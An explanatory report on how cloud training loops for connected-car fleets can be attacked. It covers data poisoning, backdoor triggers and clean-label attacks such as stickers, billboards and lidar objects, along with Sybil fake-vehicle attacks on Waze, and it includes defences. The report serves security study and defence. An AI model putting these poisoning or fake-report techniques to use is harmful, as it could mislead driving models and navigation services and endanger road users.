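# Security risks of training machine-learning models in the cloud for fleets of connected vehicles

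## How a fleet of cars trains and updates a shared model

Many new cars carry cameras, a computer and a mobile connection, which carmakers use to keep improving driver-assistance software after the sale. The cars send back telemetry, which is data such as position, speed, faults and short camera clips. The carmaker trains a machine-learning model on this data and sends the trained model to the cars wirelessly, as an over-the-air update. An operator's fleet is all the vehicles that send it data and receive its software, including privately owned cars as well as commercial vehicles such as taxis.

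Breaking into one car's computer normally compromises only that car. An attacker who alters what the shared model learns, or replaces the model during distribution, may change the behaviour of every car that installs the next release, without going near most of them.

The training pipeline is the series of steps from collecting data to releasing a new version of the model. For example, a car's cameras record a tyre lying on a motorway, and a filter in the car selects the clip. The car uploads it to a back-end server, the carmaker's machine that identifies vehicles, receives their data and sends them commands or software. People or labelling programs mark the tyre in each image. Servers then train a new version of the model on this clip and many others. These servers may belong to a cloud provider, a company that rents out computers and storage. After engineers test the new version, the fleet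 receives it, including cars that have never encountered a loose tyre.

### Tesla's patented design

*System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a European patent that Tesla applied for in 2019 and obtained in May 2025, describes in unusual detail how a fleet trains and updates a shared model. The patent addresses a shortage of training images. A network that handles ordinary roads well may do badly on tunnel exits, or on a bicycle in the front rack of a bus, and a carmaker could wait a long time to collect enough images of these by chance.

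Engineers begin with a small set of images, perhaps a hundred or a thousand, some showing a tunnel exit and some not. They run these through a copy of the neural network that already drives the cars. Each layer of the network turns the numbers from the layer before into new numbers, and the last layer gives the output that the car acts on. The engineers take the numbers from an earlier layer, often the second to last, and train a small program on them to tell tunnel exits from everything else. Karpathy calls this program a trigger classifier.

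Using the output of an intermediate layer of the network adds little work, because the car computes it anyway. That output also keeps more information about the scene than the final layer's does. In one of the patent's examples, it has 64 numbers, compared with 32 for the final layer.

In its simplest form the classifier is a list of weights, one for each number in the layer, plus an optional constant called a bias. If the layer gives 1,024 numbers, x₁ to x₁₀₂₄, then

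score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄x₁₀₂₄ + b

where the w's are the weights and b is the bias. Scores run from −1 (surely no tunnel exit) to +1 (surely one). With a threshold of 0.5, an image that scores 0.7 qualifies for upload and one that scores 0.3 stays in the car. Engineers who also want clear counter-examples can set a second threshold at −0.5 and collect whatever falls below it.

Further conditions limit how many clips the car collects. A classifier might accept at most one clip every 30 minutes, and only after 20 minutes of driving, or only at dawn and dusk, or only when the driver has just switched off an automated feature. The car sends each clip with the time, place, speed, steering angle, score, and identifiers for the network and the classifier that chose it.

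Because a trigger classifier is small, the carmaker can send a new one to cars over Wi-Fi or the mobile network without changing the core driving software. Karpathy gives the example of a classifier for cobblestones that starts gathering images within minutes of its release. A car may hold 50 to 100 classifiers and run only some at a time, and the server can set which ones run.

The server can also override the score. If several cars report an obstruction on the same slip road, the server may instruct other cars nearby to run the same classifier, or to upload their images even when the score falls short, since a picture taken from a bad angle is still useful. This is a sensible way to get varied examples, but an attacker could exploit it. A person who leaves an odd object on a busy slip road could prompt the system to collect far more footage of it than the filter alone would have, though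 Karpathy does not discuss this possibility.

Once the images arrive, a person or a slower, more accurate model confirms that they show what the classifier was looking for. Annotators label them, and engineers add them to the existing collection, setting some aside to test the finished model. The engineers then train the network and install it in the cars, for instance over the air. The old trigger classifiers become obsolete because each one relies on the intermediate outputs of the network that was replaced. The patent's first claim, the core of its legal protection, covers the car's part of the loop, from taking the pictures to driving with the updated network.

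The patent describes a design, with alternatives at nearly every step, and does not prove that Tesla's cars work this way now. Evidence of actual practice has to come from what carmakers have since told the public.

### The loop in current practice

The fullest recent account is *Rivian Autonomy & AI Roadmap*, Coconote's transcript of a December 2025 event at which managers at Rivian, an American maker of electric vehicles, explained their system. In outline, the system closely matches Tesla's patent. Software in each customer's car detects events that engineers have asked for, such as jaywalkers, large animals or drivers running red lights. A more general rule flags moments when the driver took a different path from the one the model would have chosen. Engineers can send new rules to the fleet at any time, outside the normal update schedule. When a rule is triggered, the car saves the sensor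 data from before and after the event, tags and compresses it, and uploads it. According to Rivian's chief executive, RJ Scaringe, quoted in Fortune (2025), the company then trains a large model offline and distils it, meaning that it trains a smaller model to imitate the large one and puts the smaller model in the car.

According to Coconote's transcript, Rivian labels the vast majority of its training data automatically. It does this on servers, using large models that would be too slow to run in a car. According to Rivian's own summary, its cloud also organises the uploaded data automatically.

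Before each release, Rivian runs the whole driving system through millions of miles of recorded situations in a simulator. It then runs the new version in the background of customers' cars without letting it control them, and engineers compare its output with what the driver did and what the previous version would have done. Rivian calls this apprentice mode, while most of the industry calls it shadow mode. Rivian says this second test covers tens of millions of miles.

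Elluswamy (2026), Tesla's head of AI, says in the keynote *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* that 1.3 million vehicles receive the company's self-driving software, and describes the entire fleet as a source of training data. Tesla also tests new software versions on past failures. In one case, the car passed too close to a pedestrian walking a dog at night, and the driver intervened. Engineers replayed the clip with newer software, and the car gave the pedestrian more room. A second neural network generates the simulated world for such replays, and Elluswamy says it can learn from the same dataset as the driving network. Sharing the dataset saves effort, but tampered data could, in principle, distort both the driving network and the simulation used to test it.

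European carmakers have moved in the same direction more recently. In 2024 Volkswagen's companies announced that they would collect images from customers' cars. Until then they had used specially marked development vehicles, and the Bavarian data protection authority, BayLDA, described the change as a first. According to Volkswagen Group, an upload can follow an automatic emergency stop, full braking by the driver or a sudden swerve, but only if the customer has consented. The clips go to a cloud platform run by CARIAD, the group's software company. Škoda (2026), one of the group's brands, announced that the programme would extend to around 40 European countries from January 2026 and that customers would receive improvements as software updates.

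A model can be trained on data from one group of cars and installed in another. S&P Global reports that CARIAD and the parts supplier Bosch trained a driver-assistance system on data from up to 1,500 vehicles, drawn from development vehicles and the fleets of logistics, leasing and service companies. If a system like that goes into mass production, data from a small group of cars will shape the behaviour of a very large one, and each car in the small group will have more influence on the model than any single car in Tesla's fleet has on Tesla's.

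### Poisoning, backdoors and model integrity

Data poisoning means changing what a model learns by adding or altering training data. If an attacker relabels a few thousand pictures of 30 km/h signs as 80, the next model may misread real 30 km/h signs. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker controls.

Driving models offer a lot of room for data poisoning because they reduce a very large input to a very small output. Elluswamy roughly estimates that Tesla's network turns about two billion units of input into two outputs, the next steering and acceleration commands. With that many inputs, some will correlate with the outputs by chance. If branches happen to be shaking whenever cars brake in the recordings, a network may learn to brake for shaking branches. Elluswamy describes this as an engineering difficulty, without considering an attacker, but a poisoner would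 create such a correlation on purpose.

A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only in the presence of a chosen trigger. A car might read every stop sign correctly except those with a small yellow square in one corner, which it takes for speed-limit signs. (The word is an unlucky one here. Karpathy's trigger classifier is the carmaker's own tool for choosing footage; a backdoor's trigger is the object, pattern or event that sets off the attacker's hidden behaviour.)

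*Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a survey of attacks and defences, describes an experiment of this type on four datasets of traffic-sign images. Once more than 5% of the images were poisoned, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer on over 95% of images that carried the trigger, while its accuracy on the whole test set stayed above 99%. The experiment used research datasets and no cars, but the high overall accuracy is directly relevant to how carmakers test. A simulator or shadow mode can reveal a backdoor only if the trigger appears during the test, so tens of millions of miles without a yellow square would leave this one undiscovered.

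Deng and colleagues use "poisoning" for attacks that combine a trigger with a misleading label, but poisoning requires neither. In a clean-label attack, every label is correct, so checking the labels won't expose it. For example, an attacker could put the same blue sticker on the posts of many genuine 80 km/h signs. Passing cars film the signs, and annotators correctly label them 80. The model may still learn that the sticker means 80, and later misread a 30 km/h sign as 80 because its post has a blue sticker.

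Model integrity means that the car runs the model the carmaker approved and that nobody tampered with the model's training. An attacker who swaps the pedestrian detector in a parked car for a worse one violates the first condition. If an intruder instead deletes night-time pedestrians from the training data before the model is trained and approved, the second condition fails, and comparing the car's file with the approved one cannot detect the tampering because the two files are identical.

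Much of the difficulty comes from confusing authentic data with correct data. Passwords, certificates and digital signatures help establish authenticity, meaning who sent the data, but not whether the data is right. In Coconote's transcript, a Rivian manager shows three possible paths for a car at a stop sign. The most human-like path slows almost to a halt and then rolls through, and the manager admits that much of Rivian's data looks like that. The recordings are authentic, since customers made them in their Rivians, but they show the wrong thing to do. Rivian corrects for this by ranking the candidate paths against the rules of the road, so that a full stop behind the line ranks highest. This works because the engineers already know the rule, but they have no such rule for blue stickers.

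### Where an attacker can write to the loop

An outsider or a dishonest insider can put something into the loop at six places. The reach given for each is an inference from how the loop works, not a record of actual attacks.

| Entry point | What the attacker must control | Cars within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Roadside | Something that cameras film: a sticker, a sign, a staged scene | Passing cars at first; every car that installs the next model, if the footage changes training |
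| Vehicle | One car's software or its credentials, or a crowd of fake cars | One car directly; every car that installs the next model, if the uploads change training |
| Carmaker's server | A staff account, or a flaw in the server | Every car the server can command, or every car that installs a model trained on its data |
| Labelling contractor | An annotator's account, or the software that labels automatically | Every car that installs a model trained on those labels |
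| Cloud provider | Administrator access at the provider, or a flaw in its platform | Every car that installs the next model, and possibly the fleets of other customers |
| Update channel | One car's wireless link, or the release server and the key that signs updates | One car through the link; the whole fleet through the release server |

Staging footage at the roadside requires the least access, but it is also the least certain to work. The attacker does not need to steal a password, but the footage must get past the filter and the reviewers, and may then be too diluted by other footage to affect the model. The filter may reduce this dilution by selecting clips of a particular object. If a carmaker collects 2,000 clips of tyres and an attacker staged 100 of them, the staged clips are a tiny fraction of the whole training set but 5% of the footage from which the model learns about tyres.

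Labelling contractors and cloud providers matter more at some carmakers than at others, and public documents differ on who may receive recordings. Volkswagen's privacy policy for camera recordings from test vehicles lists outside development firms, suppliers of driver-assistance parts, and hosting and IT providers among the possible recipients. Tesla's *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice* (2023) rules out sharing sensor data from the company's own test cars with third-party service providers. Neither document shows who handles footage from the cars that customers drive. Rivian's automatic labelling relies on a few large models for work that many human annotators would otherwise do. A compromised labelling model could make the same mistake in every image, whereas a careless or bribed annotator spoils only some of them.

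Rivian also uses a rented cloud in its training loop. Amazon Web Services' *How Rivian transformed its Autonomy data ingestion* describes the carmaker taking in terabytes of driving data a day and processing it for model training with Amazon's transfer and storage services. Amazon is advertising its own product, but there is little reason to doubt that the data passes through its systems.

The update channel is the only one of the six that delivers software straight to the car, and it is also where conventional security helps most. Deng and colleagues mention attackers who hijack the connection between cloud and car to inject malicious software, and note that encryption makes this harder. Signing updates makes it harder to pass off a forged file as genuine. Neither measure helps if the update was compromised before the carmaker unknowingly signed it.

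### Two bodies of research

Specialists in machine learning and specialists in network security have mostly studied different parts of this loop. In their 2021 survey, for example, Deng and colleagues describe models trained in the cloud and sent to vehicles over the air, and they judge that an attack on the cloud could affect many vehicles at once, with severe consequences. But they spend only a few paragraphs on such attacks, which they class as cyberattacks, and give most of their attention to doctored images and signs. The defences they briefly list for cloud services, including encryption and chains of hashes (short fingerprints of each piece of a file), protect data in transit, so a model poisoned before it was sent would still reach the car intact.

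Little had changed five years later, when Wu, Fung and colleagues reviewed 77 studies of telematics, the technology that connects vehicles to outside networks, in *Securing automotive data flow*. They conclude that researchers have mostly looked separately at the car's internal network, its links to other vehicles and roadside equipment, and the cloud. They base this on a comparison with 13 earlier surveys, so it is stronger evidence of how reviewers have divided the field than of what every individual experiment covered.

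*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) partly connects the two. It sorts attacks by whether they target the data, the model or the input, and its eight types include both data poisoning and man-in-the-middle attacks, in which someone intercepts the traffic between two machines. However, it focuses on the vision system and covers communications and vehicle control only where they relate to it.

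Wu and colleagues set out to review these dangers together, but they still separate two of them at an important point. They trace an attack from a compromised update server, through a tampered update, into the car's safety-critical electronics, while their diagram shows poisoning of the cloud's machine-learning platform as a parallel threat. However, an intruder who can edit the training data does not need to compromise the update server, because the carmaker will use it to deliver the poisoned model.

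## Fake vehicles that created traffic jams on Waze

Google's navigation app Waze runs a simpler version of a carmaker's loop. Drivers' phones send their positions to a server, which estimates traffic speed on each road and sends the estimates to other drivers. When a route slows down, Waze redirects drivers who would save time on another route.

When researchers first tested Waze's security, its server could not reliably check a phone's location. This left it open to a Sybil attack, in which one person uses many fake identities, here fake vehicles, to outvote the real ones. *Exploiting Social Navigation* (2014) reported that such an attack took few resources. In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015) then measured what it took to create and maintain a false traffic jam on the live service. They presented the work at a conference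 in 2016 and later published a longer version, *Ghost Riders*.

### One slow car on an empty road

Experiments on a live service could have sent real drivers on pointless detours. The researchers obtained approval from their university's ethics board, chose rural roads with almost no users, and worked between about 2 and 5 am. They continuously scanned the area for other Waze users and stopped if any came near, which happened in only two tests.

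The researchers created the fake vehicles by running the Waze app in an emulator, a program that imitates a phone on a computer, and feeding it invented GPS positions. By changing the timing of those positions, they could make a vehicle appear to drive at any speed.

On three roads in Texas, one slow virtual car was enough to make Waze display a jam when no real users were around. Waze showed congestion when the car's speed fell below 40 mph on a highway with a 65 mph limit, 20 mph on a local road with a 45 mph limit, and 15 mph on a residential street with a 25 mph limit. The team got the same results on 18 more roads in five other US states and British Columbia.

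A fake jam stayed on the map for 25 to 30 minutes if nobody else drove past, but disappeared within two to five minutes once the average speed returned to normal. Wang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could keep a jam on the map while honest drivers passed through. They sent three slow virtual cars through the same stretch of road every 10 minutes, while two fast ones simulated ordinary traffic. The jam lasted for all 50 minutes of the test.

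A laptop could run only about ten emulated phones at once, so Wang and colleagues wrote small scripts that sent Waze's server the same messages as the app. They then ran 1,000 virtual cars on one modest server, using 2% of its processor, and drove them along a secluded highway at 15 mph for an hour. Waze showed a traffic jam after five minutes and kept it on the map for the rest of the test. A single script could register 1,000 accounts in a day.

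### How Waze weighed conflicting speeds

Busier roads have real drivers whose speeds contradict the fake ones. To find out how Waze combined the two, the researchers sent a slow group and a fast group of virtual cars past the same point together, varied the size of each group, and read the resulting speed off the map. Waze displayed a speed only for congested roads, so at first even the "fast" cars had to stay below the congestion threshold. The results fitted this formula:

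speed shown = (speed of larger group × cars in larger group + mean speed × cars in smaller group) ÷ all cars

If three cars pass at 10 mph and one at 30, their mean speed is (3 × 10 + 1 × 30) ÷ 4 = 15 mph. Waze's formula in effect replaced the minority's speed with this mean and averaged again, giving (10 × 3 + 15 × 1) ÷ 4 = 11.25 mph, which is closer to the speed of the slow majority.

The formula protects honest drivers while they outnumber the fake vehicles and works against them once they don't. If two cars on a highway are going 10 mph and three are going 65, their mean speed is 43 mph and the formula gives about 56, well above the 40 mph threshold. With three cars at 10 mph and two at 65, the mean is 32 mph and the formula gives about 19. Wang and colleagues inferred the formula from outside Waze, but it also predicted Waze's speeds accurately when they repeated the test with fast cars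 at 65 mph.

An attacker needs this majority only on the targeted road. In *On the Impact of Sybil-based Attacks on Mobile Crowdsensing for Transportation*, Söderhäll, Alimadadi and Papadimitratos (2025) simulated a day's traffic in the German city of Ingolstadt, with half of the cars using a navigation service the researchers had designed. Across 54 attacks, the fake cars made up about 3% of the service's users but, on average, 76% of those on the targeted roads. Drivers who turned away from those roads took an average of 20% longer over the part of the journey where their route changed.

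Söderhäll and colleagues also confirmed that an attacker needs more fake cars when there is real traffic. On empty roads, one fake car was enough to divert a test driver. On three busier targets, they needed 4, 6 and 12. Their simulated server took a plain average of the speeds and had no check for fake cars, so a service with better filters would be harder to attack.

### Records of physical meetings

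Wang and colleagues proposed a defence that relies on the fact that a phone simulated in software can't be physically near a real one. When two phones appear to be close together, the server tells one to broadcast a random string as the name of a Wi-Fi network. The other proves it is nearby by sending the string back to the server. In tests on a highway, phones in two moving cars did this successfully 98% of the time at distances under 80 metres, and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres.

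Each successful check adds a link between two devices. Over months, the links form a graph that connects real users through chains of meetings. Fake devices can link to each other because the attacker controls both, but they can connect to the rest of the graph only through real phones that the attacker carries around.

The server then looks for groups with few links to everyone else. The researchers used SybilRank, an algorithm that a large social network had already run to find fake accounts. It starts from a few trusted points, such as hotel Wi-Fi networks at known addresses, and calculates where short random walks along the links are likely to end. Few of these walks cross into the attacker's group, so its members get low trust scores.

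In a simulation with 10,000 real users and 1,000 fake ones, this method worked very well against an attacker with one real phone. Even after that phone had made 50,000 links with real users, the probability that a random fake device scored lower than a random real one was above 0.983. A perfect method would reach 1, and guessing would give 0.5. The researchers had to invent the pattern of meetings because no public dataset recorded individual movements at a sufficient scale.

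The method fails when the attacker owns enough real devices. With 500 phones collecting meetings on behalf of the 1,000 fakes, the score fell to 0.5. Wang and colleagues consider 500 phones prohibitively expensive, which is fair for a prankster but less so for a criminal group or a state. Small groups of fakes were also harder to find, with a score of 0.90 for 20 fake devices compared with 0.99 for 100. Since one fake car can create a false jam on an empty road, the attacks that need the fewest fakes are probably the hardest for this defence to catch.

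Eryonucu and Papadimitratos (2024), in *Detecting Mobile Crowdsensing Sybil Attackers via Presence Verification*, consider an attacker who uses one phone to pose as many. In their scheme, people registering take turns sending and receiving Bluetooth signals, and two listeners compare how strongly they receive each sender. The ratio of their readings depends on the sender's distance from each listener, not on its transmission power, so several "phones" with the same ratios are probably one phone in one place. In simulation, the scheme detected fakes with high accuracy even when they made up nearly half the participants. However, it too is weaker against an attacker with several real phones in different places.

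### Ninety-nine phones in a handcart

In February 2020 the artist Simon Weckert published a demonstration with real phones. According to his page for the work, *Google Maps Hacks* (Ahlert, 2020), 99 second-hand smartphones in a handcart turned a green street red on Google Maps. Weckert told Android Authority that so many phones were too expensive to buy, even second-hand, and that friends and contacts had lent him most of them. Assembling them took more than a year.

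The artist's page doesn't explain the method, and 9to5Google's *Google Maps ‘hack’ uses 99 smartphones to create virtual traffic jams* initially warned that the demonstration might be fake. Google did not dispute it in its reply to the outlet. A spokesperson welcomed creative uses of Maps and joked that the company hadn't "quite cracked traveling by wagon". This response makes the demonstration credible, although the details of how it worked come only from Weckert.

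9to5Google reports that each phone had its own SIM card and was running navigation. The jam appeared only while the cart was moving, and Weckert often had to pull it up and down the same street. When a single car drove past with Google Maps running, the street turned green again.

One car would have made almost no difference against 99 phones under the formula that fitted Waze. Google Maps must have weighed the evidence differently. Perhaps it treated a car at normal speed as proof that the road was clear, since nobody can drive at that speed through a real jam. Such a check can work even when a large majority of the reports are false, but only if an honest driver passes.

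### Waze's defences since the experiments

The experiments are about a decade old, and Waze changed its app while the researchers were still in contact with the company. From October 2015, the app sent a user's position only while the user was driving. In 2016, after press coverage, Waze disguised the messages between app and server, but Wang and colleagues decoded them within a day. Waze then required users to verify a phone number by text message before they could see identifying details of nearby users, and the team got around this with a temporary number. These changes mainly addressed another of the study's findings, that virtual cars could follow real users, and did little to verify reported positions.

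Waze's current public rules deal mostly with reports that drivers enter by hand. *Report road hazards* advises users to make no more than one report a minute. If Waze flags users for excessive reporting, they can't report for 24 hours the first time, seven days the second and 30 days the third. The *Terms of Use* prohibit fake accounts, fake reports and reverse engineering, which gives the company grounds to remove an attacker but doesn't help it find one.

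Söderhäll and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, to the best of their knowledge, no commercial navigation service had deployed a way to prevent or detect Sybil attacks. Companies have good reasons to keep such defences secret, so this is weak evidence that none exist, but it means nobody outside Google can say with confidence whether the old attack would still work. False reports on Waze can now reach more people. In the original experiments, fake accidents also appeared on Google Maps, though fake jams did not. According to Android Authority's *Google Maps is getting some help from Waze* (2024), Google Maps now also shows police sightings from Waze drivers and asks its own users to confirm that they are still accurate.

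### From app accounts to cars

Waze trained no model in these attacks. It computed a live average, which honest drivers could correct within minutes. A false clip in a carmaker's training data has no such natural expiry, and can affect every later version of the model until someone finds and removes it. Nor does a poisoner need a majority: just over 5% of the images was enough in the traffic-sign experiment from Deng and colleagues' survey. (Outvoting matters more in federated learning, in which cars train locally and a server combines their changes to the model.)

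Fake cars, however, are harder to create than fake app accounts, which a script can register. A carmaker can install a secret cryptographic key in each car at the factory and reject any data that doesn't carry a valid signature. An attacker who wants 1,000 fake cars would then have to extract keys from real cars or break into a server that can impersonate cars. Where cars send messages directly to one another by radio, the transmitting hardware can also help expose fakes. *Sybil-TraceGuard* (2026), a study of fake identities among connected vehicles, assumes that all of an attacker's fake cars transmit from the same radio chip.

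However, a signature shows only which car sent the data. *Road Traffic Poisoning of Navigation Apps* (Raponi, Sciancalepore et al., 2020) describes an attacker who broadcasts false satellite signals in a crowded place in Rome, so that innocent people's genuine phones all report a position in Manhattan. The same transmitter next to a large car park could, in principle, make genuine cars sign false positions.

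Software in the device can often detect false satellite signals, for example by comparing the GPS position with nearby mobile masts. Raponi and colleagues point out that this is useless if the attacker owns the device and can turn the check off. They recommend that the server also look for inconsistencies, such as a group of users who suddenly jump to another city, and compare reports with data from roadside sensors. A car can supply more evidence than a phone, including wheel speed and camera images, but someone who controls the car's software could falsify those too.

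### How many reports a map change needs

Many cars use a stored map of traffic signs for functions such as speed-limit warnings, and carmakers can update it with observations from the fleet. *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (Badibanga Kalenda, Bonnifait and Mittet, 2026), a study by Renault and the Université de Technologie de Compiègne, describes how this works. When a car detects a sign that differs from its map, a server requests observations from every car that enters the area. The server groups these observations by type of sign and then by position, and keeps collecting them until confidence in the result is high enough. It then sends the new map to all the cars.

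The researchers simulated between 5 and 50 cars on a 1.2 km stretch of city road with 33 signs. Each car missed about 10% of the signs, misread about 5%, and occasionally saw signs that weren't there. They scored the resulting maps from 0 to 1, with deductions for missing and imaginary signs. Five cars produced a score of about 0.75, and more than 25 produced about 0.95. They concluded that about 30 journeys by different vehicles were enough in this setting.

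That number does not show how secure the system is, because the simulated cars were honest and mostly made their mistakes independently. If each car has a 5% chance of misreading a sign, the chance that three independent cars all misread it is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. One person who controls three cars can make them all report the same wrong sign every time. The server might accept their reports sooner than those of honest cars, because they would agree perfectly.

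If the server decides by simple majority, it needs more honest reports than the attacker can supply false ones. Withstanding 10 malicious cars would take at least 21 reports from different cars, plus a few more to allow for honest mistakes. Collecting them might take minutes on a busy street but days on a country lane, and every car would keep using the old speed limit in the meantime. A carmaker therefore has to balance protection against false reports with keeping the map up to date.

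Collecting more reports doesn't help if the sign itself is false. If someone replaces a 30 km/h sign with an 80 km/h sign, every uncompromised car that passes will report 80, with a valid signature and an accurate position.

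## Billboards that taught a traffic-light classifier the wrong cue

Someone who knows the road may notice a false speed-limit sign, but *Bait and Switch* (Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) presents an attack that leaves every sign and traffic light unchanged. The attacker puts electronic billboards beside traffic lights and uses them to teach a model to rely on the billboards instead of the lights. The attacker needs no access to a car, a server or the labels.

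The attack targets a network that classifies traffic lights in camera images as red, yellow or green. A carmaker has trained the network in one town and is now retraining it in a second, where the lights look different. While cars collect images there, the attacker's billboards show a dog when the light beside them is green, a cat when it is red and a fish when it is yellow. Once the retrained model is in use, the attacker changes the billboards to show the cat at green, the fish at red and the dog at yellow, so a model that has learned to rely on the billboards will misread the lights.

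This is a clean-label attack, so honest labelling does not protect against it. An annotator who sees a red light beside a picture of a cat correctly labels the image "red", but the label doesn't record which part of the image it is based on. Unlike the earlier clean-label attacks that Patel and colleagues cite, Bait and Switch does not require the attacker to alter any image files.

### Why a network learns the billboard

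Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on the training images. If a cat appears beside every red light, the cat predicts "red" as well as the lamp does, and nothing in the training favours the lamp over the cat. Researchers call this link a spurious correlation, and they call a model's reliance on it shortcut learning. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) gives the example of a model that recognises waterbirds by the water behind them and so tends to do worse when the bird is on land.

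A small invented example shows how the wrong cue can win. Suppose a model computes

score = w₁ × lamp + w₂ × billboard

and should give +1 for red and −1 for green. The lamp takes up little of the image and supplies a signal of +1 or −1. The billboard is bigger and supplies +3 or −3. Training starts with both weights at zero and changes each in proportion to its signal, so w₂ grows three times as fast as w₁. It stops at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3, because a red light then scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1, exactly as it should. After the switch, a red lamp beside the picture that used to mean green scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × (−3) = −0.8, and the model answers "green". With no billboard in view, a red light scores 0.1, which is still on the red side, so a test on ordinary streets could miss the problem.

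In this example, enough images of lights without billboards would correct the weights, because the lamp alone would have to produce the full score. A deep network is more flexible and could fit both kinds of image by using the billboard where there is one and the lamp everywhere else.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) notes that researchers often attribute shortcut learning to the simplicity of the misleading features. It also proves, for a regression model, that relying on such features can improve accuracy on new data that resembles the training data. A carmaker that tested its retrained model on more footage from the same streets, before the switch, might therefore see no sign of a problem.

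### Results in the simulator

Patel and colleagues ran the attack in CARLA, a driving simulator, using one town with 24 traffic lights and another with 37. A simulated car saved images whenever it was within 35 metres of a light, collecting 10,400 images of each colour in the first town and 12,400 in the second. The classifier was ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, with its last layer changed to have three outputs.

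The classifier correctly labeled 99.57% of test images in the first town but only 65.51% in the second, which is why a carmaker would retrain it. Retraining on clean images raised accuracy in the second town to 98.25%, even though the test images included billboards. The billboards therefore had little effect on a model that had not learned to use them.

The researchers then retrained the classifier with billboards at some or all of the 37 lights and used clean images from the rest. The table gives its accuracy after the switch.

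| Lights with billboards during retraining | Accuracy at those same lights | Accuracy at all lights in the town | Accuracy at all lights, billboards moved a few metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (8%) | 77% | 85% | 84% |
| 5 (14%) | 69% | 75% | 75% |
| 9 (24%) | 64% | 73% | 72% |
| 18 (49%) | 62% | 63% | 60% |
| 37 (100%) | 33.89% | same test | 35% |

The first three billboards did the most damage per billboard. At the lights that had billboards during retraining, they lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points, while the next 15 lowered it by only another 15 and the last 19 by a further 28. Accuracy fell less when the swapped billboards also appeared at lights that had none during retraining, but the drops show that the false cue carried over to those lights. The choice of pictures made little difference. With another set, accuracy fell from 99.28% to 64% when 18 lights had billboards.

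Engineers often retrain only the last layers of a network because it takes less computation. Doing so weakened the attack but did not stop it. With billboards at 18 lights, accuracy at those lights was 73.7% when the researchers retrained only the last convolutional layer and the linear layers, which hold about a fifth of the network's parameters. Accuracy was 65.7% when they also retrained one more convolutional layer, and 62.4% when they retrained the whole network.

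A model that followed only the billboards would have misread all 37 lights, so the network must still have made some use of the lamps, even though its overall result looks like random guessing between three colours. Patel and colleagues don't report which colours it confused, which matters for safety. The pairing they tested would push the model to read red as yellow, yellow as green and green as red. An attacker could easily choose a different swap to push it towards the most dangerous mistake, reading red as green.

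They also don't report how the poisoned model performed at lights without billboards. The 2024 review *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* argues that a poisoned model is unlikely to reach production because poisoning noticeably harms performance. But here the harm may appear only after the switch, when the carmaker's tests are over.

### What would change on real roads

Everything described so far happened in a simulator. Nobody appears to have tried the attack on a real fleet, so we can only reason about how well it would work there.

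The billboards are the first practical obstacle. Each one has to change with its traffic light, perhaps using a small camera, for as long as the cars are collecting data. In a city with 2,000 lights, covering 8% of them would take about 160 billboards. Drivers waiting at a junction might also notice that the advertisement changes with the light.

Data from many cities should weaken the attack further. If a carmaker trained on 100 towns like the simulated one, three lights would make up less than 0.1% of the total, and Patel and colleagues tested no share below 8%. But a carmaker would partly undo this dilution if it retrained a model for one region or used an upload filter that favours a certain kind of junction.

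Cropping the image to the light would probably help more. Apollo's *Traffic Light Perception* describes how version 2.0 of Baidu's driving platform reads a light. The car looks up the light's position on a detailed map and calculates where it should appear in the camera image. One network searches the area around that point for the light's exact outline, and a second classifies the colour inside it. A billboard several metres away would fall outside the outline, so the attacker would need to put the cue on the light or right next to it. An earlier Google paper, *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection*, describes mapping more than four thousand lights so that a car can predict where to look.

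The crop's accuracy depends on the map and the car's estimate of its own position. Apollo searches a larger area than the predicted outline because the prediction is not completely reliable. A billboard inside that area might still mislead the network that finds the light.

Using several video frames may help less than one would expect. *Video-based Traffic Light Recognition by Rockchip RV1126 for Autonomous Driving* (Fan, Kong and colleagues, 2025) uses consecutive frames to cope with hidden lights and poor lighting. If a lorry briefly blocks the view, the model can use earlier frames. But a swapped billboard gives the wrong cue in every frame, so a model that relies on it would repeat its mistake.

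Knowing the normal order of the colours is more useful. Apollo treats a yellow that follows red as red until green appears. That rule would correct the mistake the tested swap encourages at red lights. It would not stop an attacker who displayed the picture associated with green at a red light, because Apollo accepts a clear green immediately.

These protections suit a system with a separate traffic-light module. A network like Tesla's, which maps camera input directly to driving commands, may have no step that discards the billboard. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) calls shortcut learning an open challenge for such end-to-end driving. It adds that any performance gains in driving models that also process language may come from shortcuts.

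The attacker also has limited time. They have to wait until cars have installed the new model before swapping the billboards, and from then on the fleet collects images of the swapped billboards. Annotators label those correctly too, so the next round of training would teach the model that the old cue no longer works. The carmaker could recover without discovering the attack, though only after some cars had misread lights.

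### Later experiments with planted objects

In *Mirage*, Parsons and Li (2026) apply the same idea to lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. Their attacker places an object on or beside some cars where data-collection vehicles will pass. The annotators correctly label the cars as cars, and the detector learns to associate the object's reflections with that label. Later, the detector may mistake someone carrying the object as a backpack or on a bicycle rack for a car.

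The researchers designed a ball of 250 points, about a metre in radius, and added it digitally to recordings from KITTI, a research dataset, but have not built a physical version. Poisoning 16 of the 3,260 training scenes (0.5%) was enough to make the detector report a car in place of 63% of pedestrians and 83% of cyclists carrying the ball. These figures include detections with a confidence as low as 0.1.

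A poisoning rate of 0.5% is far below anything in the billboard experiment, which weakens the case for relying on dilution. But the comparison behind the 73% is incomplete. When Parsons and Li used a ball of random points for both the poisoning and the test, the average was 42%, and the detector missed every pedestrian and cyclist. They don't report how an unpoisoned detector responds to either ball. Covering a pedestrian with extra points might confuse any detector, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the poisoning.

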